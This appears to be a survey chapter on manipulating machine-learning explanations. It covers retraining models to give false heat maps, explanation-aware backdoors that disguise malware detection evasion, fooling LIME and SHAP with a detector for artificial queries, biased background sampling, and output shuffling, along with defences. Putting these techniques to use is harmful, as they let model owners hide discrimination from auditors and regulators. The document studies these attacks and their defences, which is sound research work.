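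It is less clear which part of the method achieves this. Babadi and Karimipour compared the full attack with two reduced versions. One kept only the explanation term, and the other kept only the terms that preserve the prediction and favour the attacker's text over other texts in each patch. They concluded that the explanation term drives the shift, but the heat map moved more without that term, leaving an overlap of 0.724 compared with 0.786 for the full attack. The explanation term did bring the patches slightly closer to the attacker's chosen text, with a similarity of 0.241 compared with 0.236 without it.

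## Models altered to give false explanations

Every altered image in the previous section needed its own search. In one test at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, altering ten images to fool Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An attacker who alters the model instead has to do so only once, and every explanation the model gives afterwards can be false, even for images the attacker has never seen. This requires access to the model's weights, which the model's owner always has.

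A model's owner may have the strongest motive to falsify its explanations. Suppose a developer discovers that a model for predicting incomes relies on race and sex. Removing the bias is hard, so the developer retrains the model to hide it. A regulator can test the model's accuracy on fresh data, but has no earlier explanation to compare with the new one. Heo, Joo and Moon tried this on a standard income dataset in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). The original model's explanations gave race and sex high importance, but after retraining they no longer did, and the model's accuracy was essentially the same.

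### Retraining a model to mislead

The method starts from a finished model and continues its training with an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w; w_0).$$

Here $w_0$ denotes the original weights and $w$ the new ones. $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification error, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is small when the explanations look the way the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Dombrowski and colleagues balanced two similar terms in their targeted attack, but they adjusted the pixels of one image rather than the weights that process every image.

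Heo and colleagues distinguish passive fooling, which makes explanations uninformative, from active fooling, which makes them wrong in a specific way. Passive fooling can push every heat map towards the picture's border, lower the scores of the pixels that used to matter most, or shift the map's balance point. Active fooling swaps the heat maps of two classes. To do this, the team built pictures containing both elephants and fire engines, and trained the model so that the explanation for "African elephant" would highlight the fire engine.

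The team altered each of three well-known ImageNet classifiers in eight ways. The originals ranked the correct label first for 72% to 76% of the validation images. The altered versions lost 1.6 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 0.2 to 3.1. On the top-5 measure, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, the average loss was 0.8 points. A buyer who knew the original's exact accuracy might notice such a drop, but a regulator seeing the model for the first time would not.

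Passive fooling of Grad-CAM succeeded on 67% to 99.9% of 10,000 validation images that the team had not used for retraining. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the range was 27% to 99.9%. These rates depend on thresholds the team chose, so they are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures. Active fooling was much less reliable. Swapping the LRP maps worked about 95% of the time on the VGG19 classifier but never on DenseNet121.

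The deception carried over unevenly to other explanation methods. Models retrained to fool LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 45% of images, averaged over the passive attacks, while models retrained to fool Grad-CAM fooled LRP on only 15%.

The team also tested whether retraining had really made a model rely on the border of the picture, as its new explanations indicated. They disturbed an image's pixels in the order of importance given by a heat map and measured how quickly the model's score fell. In an altered DenseNet121, using the original model's heat map lowered the score almost exactly as fast as it had in the original model. Using the altered model's own heat map lowered the score more slowly than picking pixels at random. The altered model therefore still relied on much the same parts of the picture as before, although its explanations highlighted other parts. The team reports this check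 for only one of the 24 altered models.

### Why there is room for a false explanation

A model can keep its predictions and change its explanations because training barely constrains its output on most possible inputs. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) start from the common assumption that real data occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all inputs. For instance, a random grid of pixels almost never looks like a photograph. Training and testing fix the model's output on this surface, and therefore how the output changes along it, but not how it changes in directions that lead off the surface. The gradient includes those directions too.

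Their example is a bank that scores applicants by

$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}},$$

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient exposes the discrimination at once. The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}$ is therefore zero, and the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a single decision. Adding it 1,000 times gives

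$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 400.1\,x_{\text{income}} - 1000\,x_{\text{taxes}}.$$

Gender now accounts for less than 0.1% of the total weight, and the explanation suggests that the bank cares only about money.

An alert auditor would catch this version. The contributions of income and taxes nearly cancel, and adding them gives the original 0.1 times income. The auditor could also test a made-up applicant whose taxes are wrong by 0.01. That error moves the score by 10, more than five times the 1.8 gap between a man and a woman with the same income. But the trick is harder to spot in an image classifier, which has thousands of inputs and no simple rule connecting them.

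Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the inputs have $D$ dimensions, the data surface has only $d$, and the classifier's gradients are bounded. Then for any target explanation there is a second classifier that gives exactly the same output everywhere on the surface, and whose gradient satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde{h}_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D},$$

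where $\tilde{h}$ is the second classifier's explanation and $h^t$ is the target. The proof leaves the gradient alone in the $d$ directions along the surface and sets it equal to the target in all the others. After rescaling, the squared error in each of the $d$ directions is at most 1, so the average cannot exceed $d/D$. If small colour images with 3,072 values varied in only 30 independent ways, the bound would be about 0.01.

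The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it. So the team also trained altered networks on three collections of small images, with a target heat map in the shape of the number 42. The explanations had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network gave false explanations under the input gradient, integrated gradients and a third method that multiplies the gradient by the input. If the false part of the explanation lies off the data surface, removing it should help. A later section assesses this remedy, known as tangent-space projection.

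### Counterfactuals that favour one group

Counterfactual explanations have a different weakness, which comes from how software searches for them. Many methods start from the applicant's own data and move step by step towards a lower value of

$$G(x, z) = \lambda\,(f(z) - 1)^2 + d(x, z),$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's probability of approval for the candidate $z$ and $d$ is the distance from the applicant $x$. A search of this kind behaves like a ball rolling downhill. It stops in whichever valley it reaches first, even if a better one lies closer to the applicant in another direction.

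Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that exploit how a counterfactual search depends on its starting point. The search looks for changes to an applicant's data that would reverse the model's decision, and the applicant is advised to make them. Starting from the applicant's true data, the search finds large changes, so the advice is demanding. Starting from the same data plus a small fixed perturbation $\delta$, it finds smaller ones. An auditor who runs the search on true data finds that men and women get equally demanding advice. The model's owner then adds $\delta$ to men's records before running the same search, and men get easier advice. In the paper's loan example, $\delta$ changes a man's age by half a year.

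The largest effect was in a model that predicts violent crime in US communities, where a prediction of low risk is the desired outcome. The average distance to a better prediction was 35.7 for predominantly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. With $\delta$ added, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. Across the other seven combinations of search method and dataset, the reduction was only 1.8- to 4.5-fold. The paper's introduction says that the manipulation does not reduce accuracy, but in its results accuracy fell by up to 3.3 points.

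Unlike the heat maps, these counterfactuals are accurate, since each one would change the model's decision if the applicant followed it. They are deceptive because they imply that no easier change would work. The deception depends on the owner knowing which search the auditor will run. When the search began from a randomly altered copy of the applicant's data, the advantage shrank to 1.2 times.

### Explanation-aware backdoors

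In these models, $\delta$ works like a secret key, and the model seems fair to anyone who lacks it. Attackers have long used the same idea to control predictions. A model with an ordinary backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, such as a small sticker in a photograph, and then gives a label the attacker chose. Heat maps tend to expose these backdoors because they highlight the trigger the model is responding to.

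An explanation-aware backdoor removes this giveaway. In an early version by Tom Viering and colleagues in 2019, as Baniecki and Biecek describe it, the model gave false Grad-CAM maps by default, and the trigger brought back the original ones. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger then showed in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) how one trigger could control both the prediction and the explanation. They published the work in 2023 as *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*.

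The attacker takes a well-trained model and continues its training on a mixture of normal images and images with the trigger added. The loss for each image is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = (1-\lambda)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda\cdot \text{dist}\big(h(x),\, r_x\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the error in predicting the label $y$, $h(x)$ is the explanation the model currently gives, and $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants for that image. For normal images, $y$ is the correct label and $r_x$ is the clean model's explanation, so the altered model learns to look innocent. The three variants differ in what the attacker asks for when the trigger is present:

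- In the prediction-preserving variant, $y$ stays correct and $r_x$ is a false explanation.
- In the dual variant, $y$ is the attacker's label and $r_x$ is a false explanation.
- In the explanation-preserving variant, $y$ is the attacker's label and $r_x$ is the clean model's explanation of the same image without the trigger.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network with a clean accuracy of 91.9%. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the picture, and the false explanation was a large square. The team attacked the input gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which weights a network's activation maps by relevance scores passed backwards through the layers. The ranges below cover all three methods.

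| Variant | Accuracy without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | 91.3–91.7% | 81.6–89.3% of labels still correct |
| Dual | 91.7% | 100% of images get the attacker's label |
| Explanation-preserving | 90.9–91.6% | 99.8–100% of images get the attacker's label |

The prediction-preserving variant still reduced accuracy on triggered images by up to 10 points. The victim is unlikely to notice, because only the attacker knows the trigger and can measure the drop.

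A single model could also hold four triggers, each producing a different shape in the heat map. In another test, the false explanation was a fixed random blur, meant to suggest that the explanation tool had broken, and Grad-CAM reproduced it almost perfectly. Input gradients were harder to control. They naturally produce scattered specks, so large areas were hard to fill, and attempts to invert the original map often failed.

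SentiNet and Februus, two automatic defences that search heat maps for triggers, failed against the explanation-preserving variant. Februus cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but at least 99.9% of attacks using the explanation-preserving variant still worked.

### The Android malware case

The same method also works on data other than images. The team attacked a neural network that classifies Android apps as malicious or benign from features such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. The data came from a collection of 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. The training apps dated from 2014 and the test apps from 2015 and 2016.

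The explanation-preserving variant suits images, but Noppel and colleagues point out that it makes little sense for malware, because an app labelled benign would come with an explanation full of malicious features, so they chose the dual variant. The trigger was a set of extra entries that did not affect how the app ran, and the false explanation listed the ten most common features of benign apps.

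With the trigger added, the altered model labelled every malicious app in the test set as benign. On average, 99.9% of the ten highest-ranked features matched the attacker's list. The original model still detected 70% of the malicious apps that carried the trigger.

Without the trigger, the altered model was hard to tell from the original. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught), was 0.672, compared with 0.679 before. But recall rose from 70% to 81% and precision fell from 66% to 57%, so the altered model caught more malware and raised more false alarms. The explanations of normal apps kept 88% of their top ten features. A buyer who had the original model could have noticed these differences, but most buyers never see the original.

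### How far a backdoor reaches

The attacker needs control of the training process, because the loss function contains the explanation. A victim who trains the model on trusted machines is safe from this version of the attack. Planting the same behaviour in gradient-based explanations through poisoned data alone has so far been resource-intensive and unstable, as the student project described earlier found.

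A backdoor also tends to fool only the explanation method it was trained on. The table gives the average distance between the attacker's target explanation and the explanation a user would get for a triggered image, so a low number means the deception worked.

| Method the user runs | Trained to fool gradient | Trained to fool Grad-CAM | Trained to fool Relevance-CAM | Trained to fool all three |
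|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.12 | 2.32 | 2.31 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Relevance-CAM | 1.61 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Attacks transfer somewhat between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which work in similar ways, but almost never between either of them and the gradient. As the last column shows, checking several methods gives a defender only limited protection, because an attacker who expects those methods can train against all of them together. However, no attacker can prepare for every method a user might pick. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extends this kind of attack to LIME and SHAP, which the next section covers.

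Adding random noise to the input is a poor way to disable the trigger, because the model's normal accuracy collapses long before the trigger stops working. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, weakened the attack only until the Karlsruhe team included it in the backdoor's training. The attack then worked fully again, and accuracy stayed at 89% to 90%. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of top-5 accuracy before SmoothGrad's maps looked convincingly false. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Heo's team used ImageNet, retrained against the plain gradient and wanted every explanation to be false, while a backdoor has to change only the explanations of triggered images.

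### Splitting the attack in two

With an explanation-aware backdoor, the attacker chooses the false explanation during training and can't later adapt it to a particular image, which can make it less convincing. In 2025, Noppel and Wressnegger described composite attacks that avoid this limitation. The attacker first poisons the training data to plant an ordinary backdoor, which controls the label. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and slightly alters the remaining pixels to control the heat map.

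For the composite attack, poisoning 1% of the training data is enough, and the attacker needs no access to the training process. But the attacker must know the finished model's weights and run a new search for every image, so the attack lacks the low computing requirements that made backdoors attractive.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's label in nearly every case. With Grad-CAM, the average distance from an honest model's explanation was 0.124 when the attacker used the trigger alone, 0.015 for an explanation-aware backdoor and 0.001 for the composite attack. When the target explanation was an artificial square, the backdoor came closer to it than the composite attack did, with a distance of 0.047 compared with 0.073.

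The composite attack hides its trigger less completely than the explanation-aware backdoor does. In a test where the attacker tried to move all the importance to the opposite corner, the researchers measured how much of the trigger fell inside the area Grad-CAM highlighted. At the most sensitive setting, it was 100% for an ordinary backdoor, 39% for the composite attack and zero for the explanation-aware backdoor. The attacker cannot alter the trigger's pixels, and a separate experiment showed that heat maps are harder to forge in and around unaltered parts of the picture.

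The researchers also tried the finished images on separately trained models with the same backdoor. The images still changed the label at least 99.8% of the time, but they no longer forged the heat maps. An attacker who guesses wrong about the model can therefore still cause a false label, but can't use the heat map to hide the attack.

### Repairing an altered model

A buyer who suspects a backdoor could retrain the model, but this takes data and computing power that many buyers lack. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, propose a repair that needs no training. It targets batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range. When the model is in use, this step computes

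$$z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \hat{\mu}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ are a mean and a variance stored during training, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers.

Kadir and colleagues compared attacked models with their clean originals, layer by layer. The attack left the other layers almost unchanged in networks with batch normalisation, but changed them much more when the team removed batch normalisation and attacked again. The team concludes that the attack works partly by changing $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the scale and shift that batch normalisation learns. Their repair discards both and rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the images the model is currently processing.

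On CIFAR-10, the repair cut the success rate of the dual variant's trigger from 100% to 1–10%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 10% to 71–85%, still below the models' 91% on clean images. Grad-CAM's average error relative to the original explanation fell from 0.35 to 0.04 when the attacker had trained with the same error measure. In tests of the prediction-preserving variant, the repair did not reduce accuracy on clean images, so a buyer could apply it without knowing whether the model had a backdoor.

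The repair worked less well for input gradients. In one test on traffic signs, the trigger of an explanation-preserving backdoor still changed the label 57% of the time after the repair. Kadir and colleagues attribute the poor quality of the repaired maps to the instability of gradient explanations, but that cannot explain why the trigger still worked. The repair works best when the model processes more than five images at once, although the errors were already small with one.

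More fundamentally, the repair can remove only what the attacker stored in those layers. Attacks on networks without batch normalisation, or with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ frozen, gave the attacker's label in 86% to 100% of cases. The team leaves the defence of networks without these layers to future work. An attacker could also choose not to change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in a model that has batch normalisation, but Kadir and colleagues expect this to lower accuracy on clean data enough for the buyer to notice.

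## Misleading LIME and SHAP through the data points they use

LIME and SHAP explain a model using its outputs on altered inputs, most of which do not match any real person. For example, when SHAP combines some features of a 19-year-old applicant with the rest from a background record, the result may be a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. The model's credit score for this artificial applicant affects the explanation but not anyone's loan. A model's owner can therefore manipulate the explanation by changing only the outputs on artificial inputs, without changing any real decision.

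A model with two yes/no features shows how much this can achieve. Feature A is protected, such as race, and feature B is harmless. In the real data they always agree, so every real person is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). SHAP explains the decision for (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the background. The Shapley formula then has only two terms per feature:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big],$$

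$$\phi_B = \tfrac12\big[f(0,1) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(1,1) - f(1,0)\big].$$

The table compares a model that uses A with one that gives the same answers on real rows but follows B on the other two.

| Query | Real person? | Model using A | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0 | 1 |
| **Attribution of A** | | **1** | **0** |
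| **Attribution of B** | | **0** | **1** |

For the first model, $\phi_A = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1$ and $\phi_B = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$. For the second, $\phi_A = 0$ and $\phi_B = 1$. The protected feature now gets zero attribution, even though both models make the same decision about every real person.

The owner can also choose any attributions in between. If the model returns $p$ for (1, 0) and $q$ for (0, 1), the attributions are $\phi_A = (1 + p - q)/2$ and $\phi_B = (1 - p + q)/2$. They add up to 1, as SHAP requires, but the split depends on $p$ and $q$. In a model with many features, the owner can choose far more of the outputs, because there are many ways to mix the input with a background record, and only the unmixed input and record are certain to be real.

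The features don't have to agree perfectly. If A and B differed for one person in 100, the altered model would change only that person's decision, and the explanation for (1, 1) would flip just as completely.

### Separate answers for artificial inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this weakness into a practical attack. Their attacker wants to use a biased model for decisions such as bail or credit, but has to let customers and regulators query it. An auditor can run LIME or SHAP on the deployed system itself and still get a false result, whereas in fairwashing with a substitute model, the operator hands out explanations of the substitute.

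The system combines a biased model $f$, a harmless substitute $\psi$ and a detector that chooses between them:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To train the detector, the attacker copies a sample of real records and alters the copies the way the explanation method would. LIME adds random noise to every feature, while SHAP replaces a random subset of features with values from the background data. The attacker labels the originals real and the copies artificial, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, which is often easy. When the researchers compressed one dataset and its LIME-style copies to two dimensions and plotted them, the two groups occupied visibly different areas.

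They tested the attack on three datasets. COMPAS holds the criminal records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased model based its predictions only on the protected feature. On the first two datasets, the substitute used one or two invented features uncorrelated with race. On German Credit, it used loan payments relative to income.

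The first three columns of figures show how often the protected feature no longer ranked first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the system built to fool SHAP made the same prediction as the biased model on real records.

| Dataset | Protected feature | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Agreement with biased model (SHAP attack) |
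|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

The attack on LIME was nearly perfect, and the system built to carry it out made the same predictions as the biased model on every real record. In one COMPAS example, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while an invented feature received a coefficient of 0.42.

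SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread importance over several features when no single one stands out. They claim in their introduction that the explanations did not flag the protected feature as important for any test case, but their SHAP results contradict this.

The agreement figures also show a drawback that the toy example did not have. The system's output differs from the biased model's only when the detector classifies a real record as artificial, so on Communities and Crime the detector must have misclassified at least a quarter of the real communities in the test. An owner who wanted to discriminate consistently would have failed in those cases.

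The attack on LIME needs a fairly accurate detector, with an F1 score above about 0.8 on COMPAS, beyond which LIME is very vulnerable. SHAP's explanations start to shift at an F1 score of about 0.45, but hiding race completely requires a very accurate detector. Changing the explanation method's settings gave little protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the number of background clusters changed from 10 to 5 or 15. A system built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, though, so an attacker has to guess which tool the auditor will use or prepare for both.

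The biased models based their decisions only on a protected feature, so anyone who compared decisions across groups would have seen the discrimination without needing an explanation of the model. Explanations matter more when people already know about a gap between groups but disagree about its cause.

### Choosing the background data

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) considers that dispute. An auditor has every score a company's model gave to men and women, and finds that men do better. The company replies that the model doesn't use gender and that the gap comes from legitimate features that differ between the groups. The auditor decides to check this with SHAP, comparing women with a background of men. Averaged over both groups, the SHAP values add up to the gap, so a large value for gender would contradict the company's claim. For privacy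 reasons, the company supplies only a sample of full records from each group. Sampling is normal practice, and common tools in the SHAP library cut large backgrounds to 100 records.

Here the attacker leaves the model unchanged and manipulates the sample of data used to explain it. *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) describes an earlier method that creates a false background dataset with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many copies of the dataset, then repeatedly swaps values between copies, adds small random changes, and keeps the copies that bring the explanation closest to the attacker's target. The attacker needs only the model's outputs, not knowledge of how it works.

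The same approach had already worked on partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) used it on a model of heart attack risk in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. The attacker could make sex look either influential or unimportant by altering three other columns of the data, but not the sex column.

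Evolved data can look wrong, though, because swapping and random changes ignore how features relate to each other. Laberge and colleagues avoid this by using only real records and choosing which ones to include. They exploit the fact that the SHAP value for gender is an average over background records:

$$\Phi_{\text{gender}}(\omega) = \sum_j \omega_j\, \Phi_{\text{gender}}(z_j).$$

Here $z_j$ is a man's record, $\Phi_{\text{gender}}(z_j)$ is the value SHAP would give if he were the whole background, and $\omega_j$ is the chance of drawing him. An honest company gives every man the same chance. A dishonest one looks for weights that minimise

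$$\beta\sum_j \omega_j\, \Phi_{\text{gender}}(z_j) + \lambda\, \mathcal{W}(\omega),$$

where $\beta$ is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the honest value, so that the first term shrinks the attribution. $\mathcal{W}$ measures how far the model's scores in the weighted sample have drifted from its scores for all men, and $\lambda$ sets how much the company cares about that drift.

Suppose four men have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and SHAP gives gender values of −0.4, 0, −0.4 and 0 when it uses each man as the background. The average over all four is −0.2. If the company submits only the second and fourth men, the average is 0. Half the sample still scores 0.9 and half 0.5, so an auditor who checks the scores finds nothing unusual. The score gap between men and women also stays the same, so SHAP assigns the missing −0.2 to other features.

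This works only if gender interacts with other features in the model. If the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, swapping a woman's gender for a man's changes the score by the same amount whichever man is the background, so the attacker gains nothing by selecting background records.

The experiments covered COMPAS, Communities and Crime, Adult Income (US census data) and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. In 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the protected feature's attribution typically shrank by about 90% on COMPAS and the marketing data, and by about 50% on the other two. In one attack on Adult Income, gender's attribution went from the most negative to the sixth most negative.

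The genetic search did worse. The auditor's tests quickly detected it on the marketing and community data, and on Adult Income it reduced the attribution by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours.

Laberge and colleagues report that the auditor consistently failed to detect biased sampling. But in their scenario, the company runs the auditor's two statistical tests itself and keeps only attacks that the tests detect less than 10% of the time. The result shows that an auditor can't rely on tests the company can run in advance. The tests also compare only the model's scores, because the auditor doesn't have the other features for the full dataset. The auditor would stop the attack by drawing the sample instead of letting the company do it.

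The method has trouble hiding several related features at once. Adult Income also records marital status and family relationship, both of which can reveal gender. When the team tried to hide all three, two attributions fell considerably and the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

A vendor can influence SHAP before anyone picks the background data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes an attack through data preparation, such as grouping a continuous feature like age into ranges. The vendor searches for the grouping that moves a protected feature furthest down SHAP's ranking, while limiting how much fidelity the explanation loses. The auditor receives only the prepared data, so never sees the alternatives.

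### Reordering the scores

SHAP is built on averages, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its numbers. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) exploit this in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, using a program that sits between the model and its users. The model scores a batch of people without using gender. The program then reassigns some of the scores so that men get the higher ones. If a woman scored 0.8 and a man 0.6, the program swaps their scores, and the average is still 0.7.

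SHAP measures gender's contribution by comparing the average score when everyone in the batch has the same gender with the average when genders vary. The program leaves the scores unchanged in the first case and only reorders them in the second, so the averages are equal and gender's exact Shapley value is zero.

In practice, SHAP software uses estimates and other shortcuts, which can reveal the manipulation. On German Credit, when the program put all men above all women, SHAP ranked gender first for 67.1% of applicants. When the program reordered only the top 15% of scores, that figure fell to 1.7%, although gender still came second for 25.8%. An attacker can hide the manipulation better by reordering only the top scores, and may lose little if only the top candidates get the job or the loan.

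*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, June 2026) makes the swaps smaller and random. Its identity re-association attack keeps the ranked list of scores but changes which person has each score. In one version, whenever a woman ranks directly above a man, the program swaps them with a set probability, and it repeats this over several passes. The other version allows slightly longer jumps. The aim is to make the system look fair on standard measures while SHAP gives gender no importance.

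On a diabetes dataset, the attack seems to achieve this. Under a logistic regression model, one gender originally received the outcome counted as favourable 2.40 times as often as the other. After ten passes with a swap probability of 0.25, the ratio was 0.99, and SHAP's value for gender was effectively zero. But another measure, which compares error rates between men and women, moved from 0.03 to −0.26, where 0 is ideal, so an auditor who checked both measures would have seen a new disparity replace the original one.

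On German Credit, the gap between men and women mostly narrowed with logistic regression but widened in five of six settings with a neural network, in the worst case from −0.06 to −0.14. The published algorithm explains most of this difference because it only moves women down the ranking, which narrows the gap if women start ahead and widens it if they start behind.

These experiments are limited in scope. The tests used a fifth of each dataset, about 104 of 520 patients and 200 of 1,000 applicants. The SHAP results cover only the diabetes data, and Khan and Khan leave defences to future work. The paper makes a reasonable case that SHAP can fail to reveal small random swaps when a system scores people in batches, but it gives no evidence that an auditor looking for the swaps would miss them.

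Yuan and Dasgupta acknowledge that the attack becomes harder if the explanation software requests one score at a time, because the program then has to remember earlier requests, and consistency checks may expose it. In one simple check, an auditor could score the same person alone and in a batch and compare the results. With random swaps, even sending the same batch twice might give different scores. These checks make less sense for a system whose scores are supposed to depend on who else is in the batch, such as one that ranks job candidates against each other.

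### Repairing the queries

Most proposed fixes target Slack's attack by making the explanation method's queries look like real data, so that the detector cannot tell them apart.

The most direct repair is to sample closer to the data. Sahra Ghalebikesabi and colleagues changed SHAP to replace missing features with values from records similar to the one it is explaining. Baniecki and Biecek report that this version withstood the attack. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, call this a notable achievement but say it is unclear how the explanations compare in quality with ordinary SHAP's, or whether they keep its mathematical properties. Similarly, Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja made both LIME and SHAP more robust by training data generators to produce realistic queries.

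A second repair lets people rule out impossible inputs. In a version of LIME by Aditya Shrotri and colleagues, the user writes constraints that every altered copy must satisfy, such as a rule that nobody's years in work can exceed their age. In their experiments, the constrained explanations were less susceptible to the attack. Comparing them with unconstrained ones also helped reveal a discriminatory model, since a model not built to deceive is less likely to behave differently on impossible inputs. But writing the constraints takes expert knowledge, and the method handles only discrete data.

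Knockoff variables automate part of this. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its statistical relationships with the other features, so swapping the two leaves the overall pattern of the data unchanged. Kristin Blesch and colleagues used knockoffs in place of background values when computing SHAP, and this defended against Slack's attack on a credit dataset. In the worked example, B's knockoff would always have to match A, so SHAP would never query (1, 0) or (0, 1). However, according to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), knockoffs follow the original distribution only under certain conditions, which most realistic cases don't meet.

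Carmichael and Scheirer instead keep the usual queries and remove the suspicious ones. The auditor first collects ordinary records and their labels. For each artificial query, the method finds the most similar ordinary records and checks whether the model's answer fits their labels. A query is abnormal if its answer disagrees with its neighbours' labels more than nearly all ordinary records disagree with theirs. A large number of abnormal queries suggests an attempt to hide a feature the model uses, and removing these queries before computing the explanation should reveal that feature. The method needs only the model's final decisions, not its probabilities.

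It detected the attack and largely undid it in tests with LIME and SHAP on real datasets. In an example using the Communities and Crime dataset, the share of white residents again ranked as the most influential feature, though Baniecki and Biecek describe the recovery as partial.

This defence relies on the substitute model's answers looking out of place. The answers from Slack's substitutes did because those models used features unrelated to race. If an attacker instead chose a substitute based on a feature closely correlated with race, its answers would usually match the neighbours'. In the worked example, the query (1, 0) is equally close to both kinds of real person, one labelled 0 and the other 1, so the two models' answers look equally abnormal.

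Better queries also don't help when the attacker chooses the data. A method that samples near the real data has to learn what real data look like, so if the company supplies a biased sample, the method will learn from that sample. Baniecki and Biecek's survey found that defences had not clearly addressed data poisoning. Later work, including *SHLIME* (2025), a defence that covers both LIME and SHAP, has continued to focus on Slack's attack.

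### Whether explanations should cover unrealistic inputs

The repairs raise a question that researchers argued about before anyone considered attackers. An explanation can describe how a model responds to any input, or only how it behaves on realistic ones. In SHAP, the choice comes down to what happens to the features outside the subset $S$:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

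The marginal version, used so far, fills in the missing features $\bar S$ without regard to the known features $S$, so it can create impossible people. The conditional version averages only over realistic people who share the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when all features are independent.

To compare them in the worked example, suppose half of the population is (0, 0), half is (1, 1), and the background is the whole population. The average prediction is 0.5, so the attributions for (1, 1) must add up to 0.5.

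| Version of SHAP | Model using A | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A = 0.5, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0.5 |
| Conditional | A = 0.25, B = 0.25 | A = 0.25, B = 0.25 |

In the conditional version, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1 and they share the credit. The owner can't influence this by changing the model's answers for (1, 0) or (0, 1), because the calculation never uses them.

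Supporters of the conditional version can argue that this is the right outcome. The two models make the same decision about each real person, so explanations of those decisions need not differ. Training also doesn't determine a model's outputs on impossible inputs, so those outputs may mean little even for a model that wasn't built to deceive.

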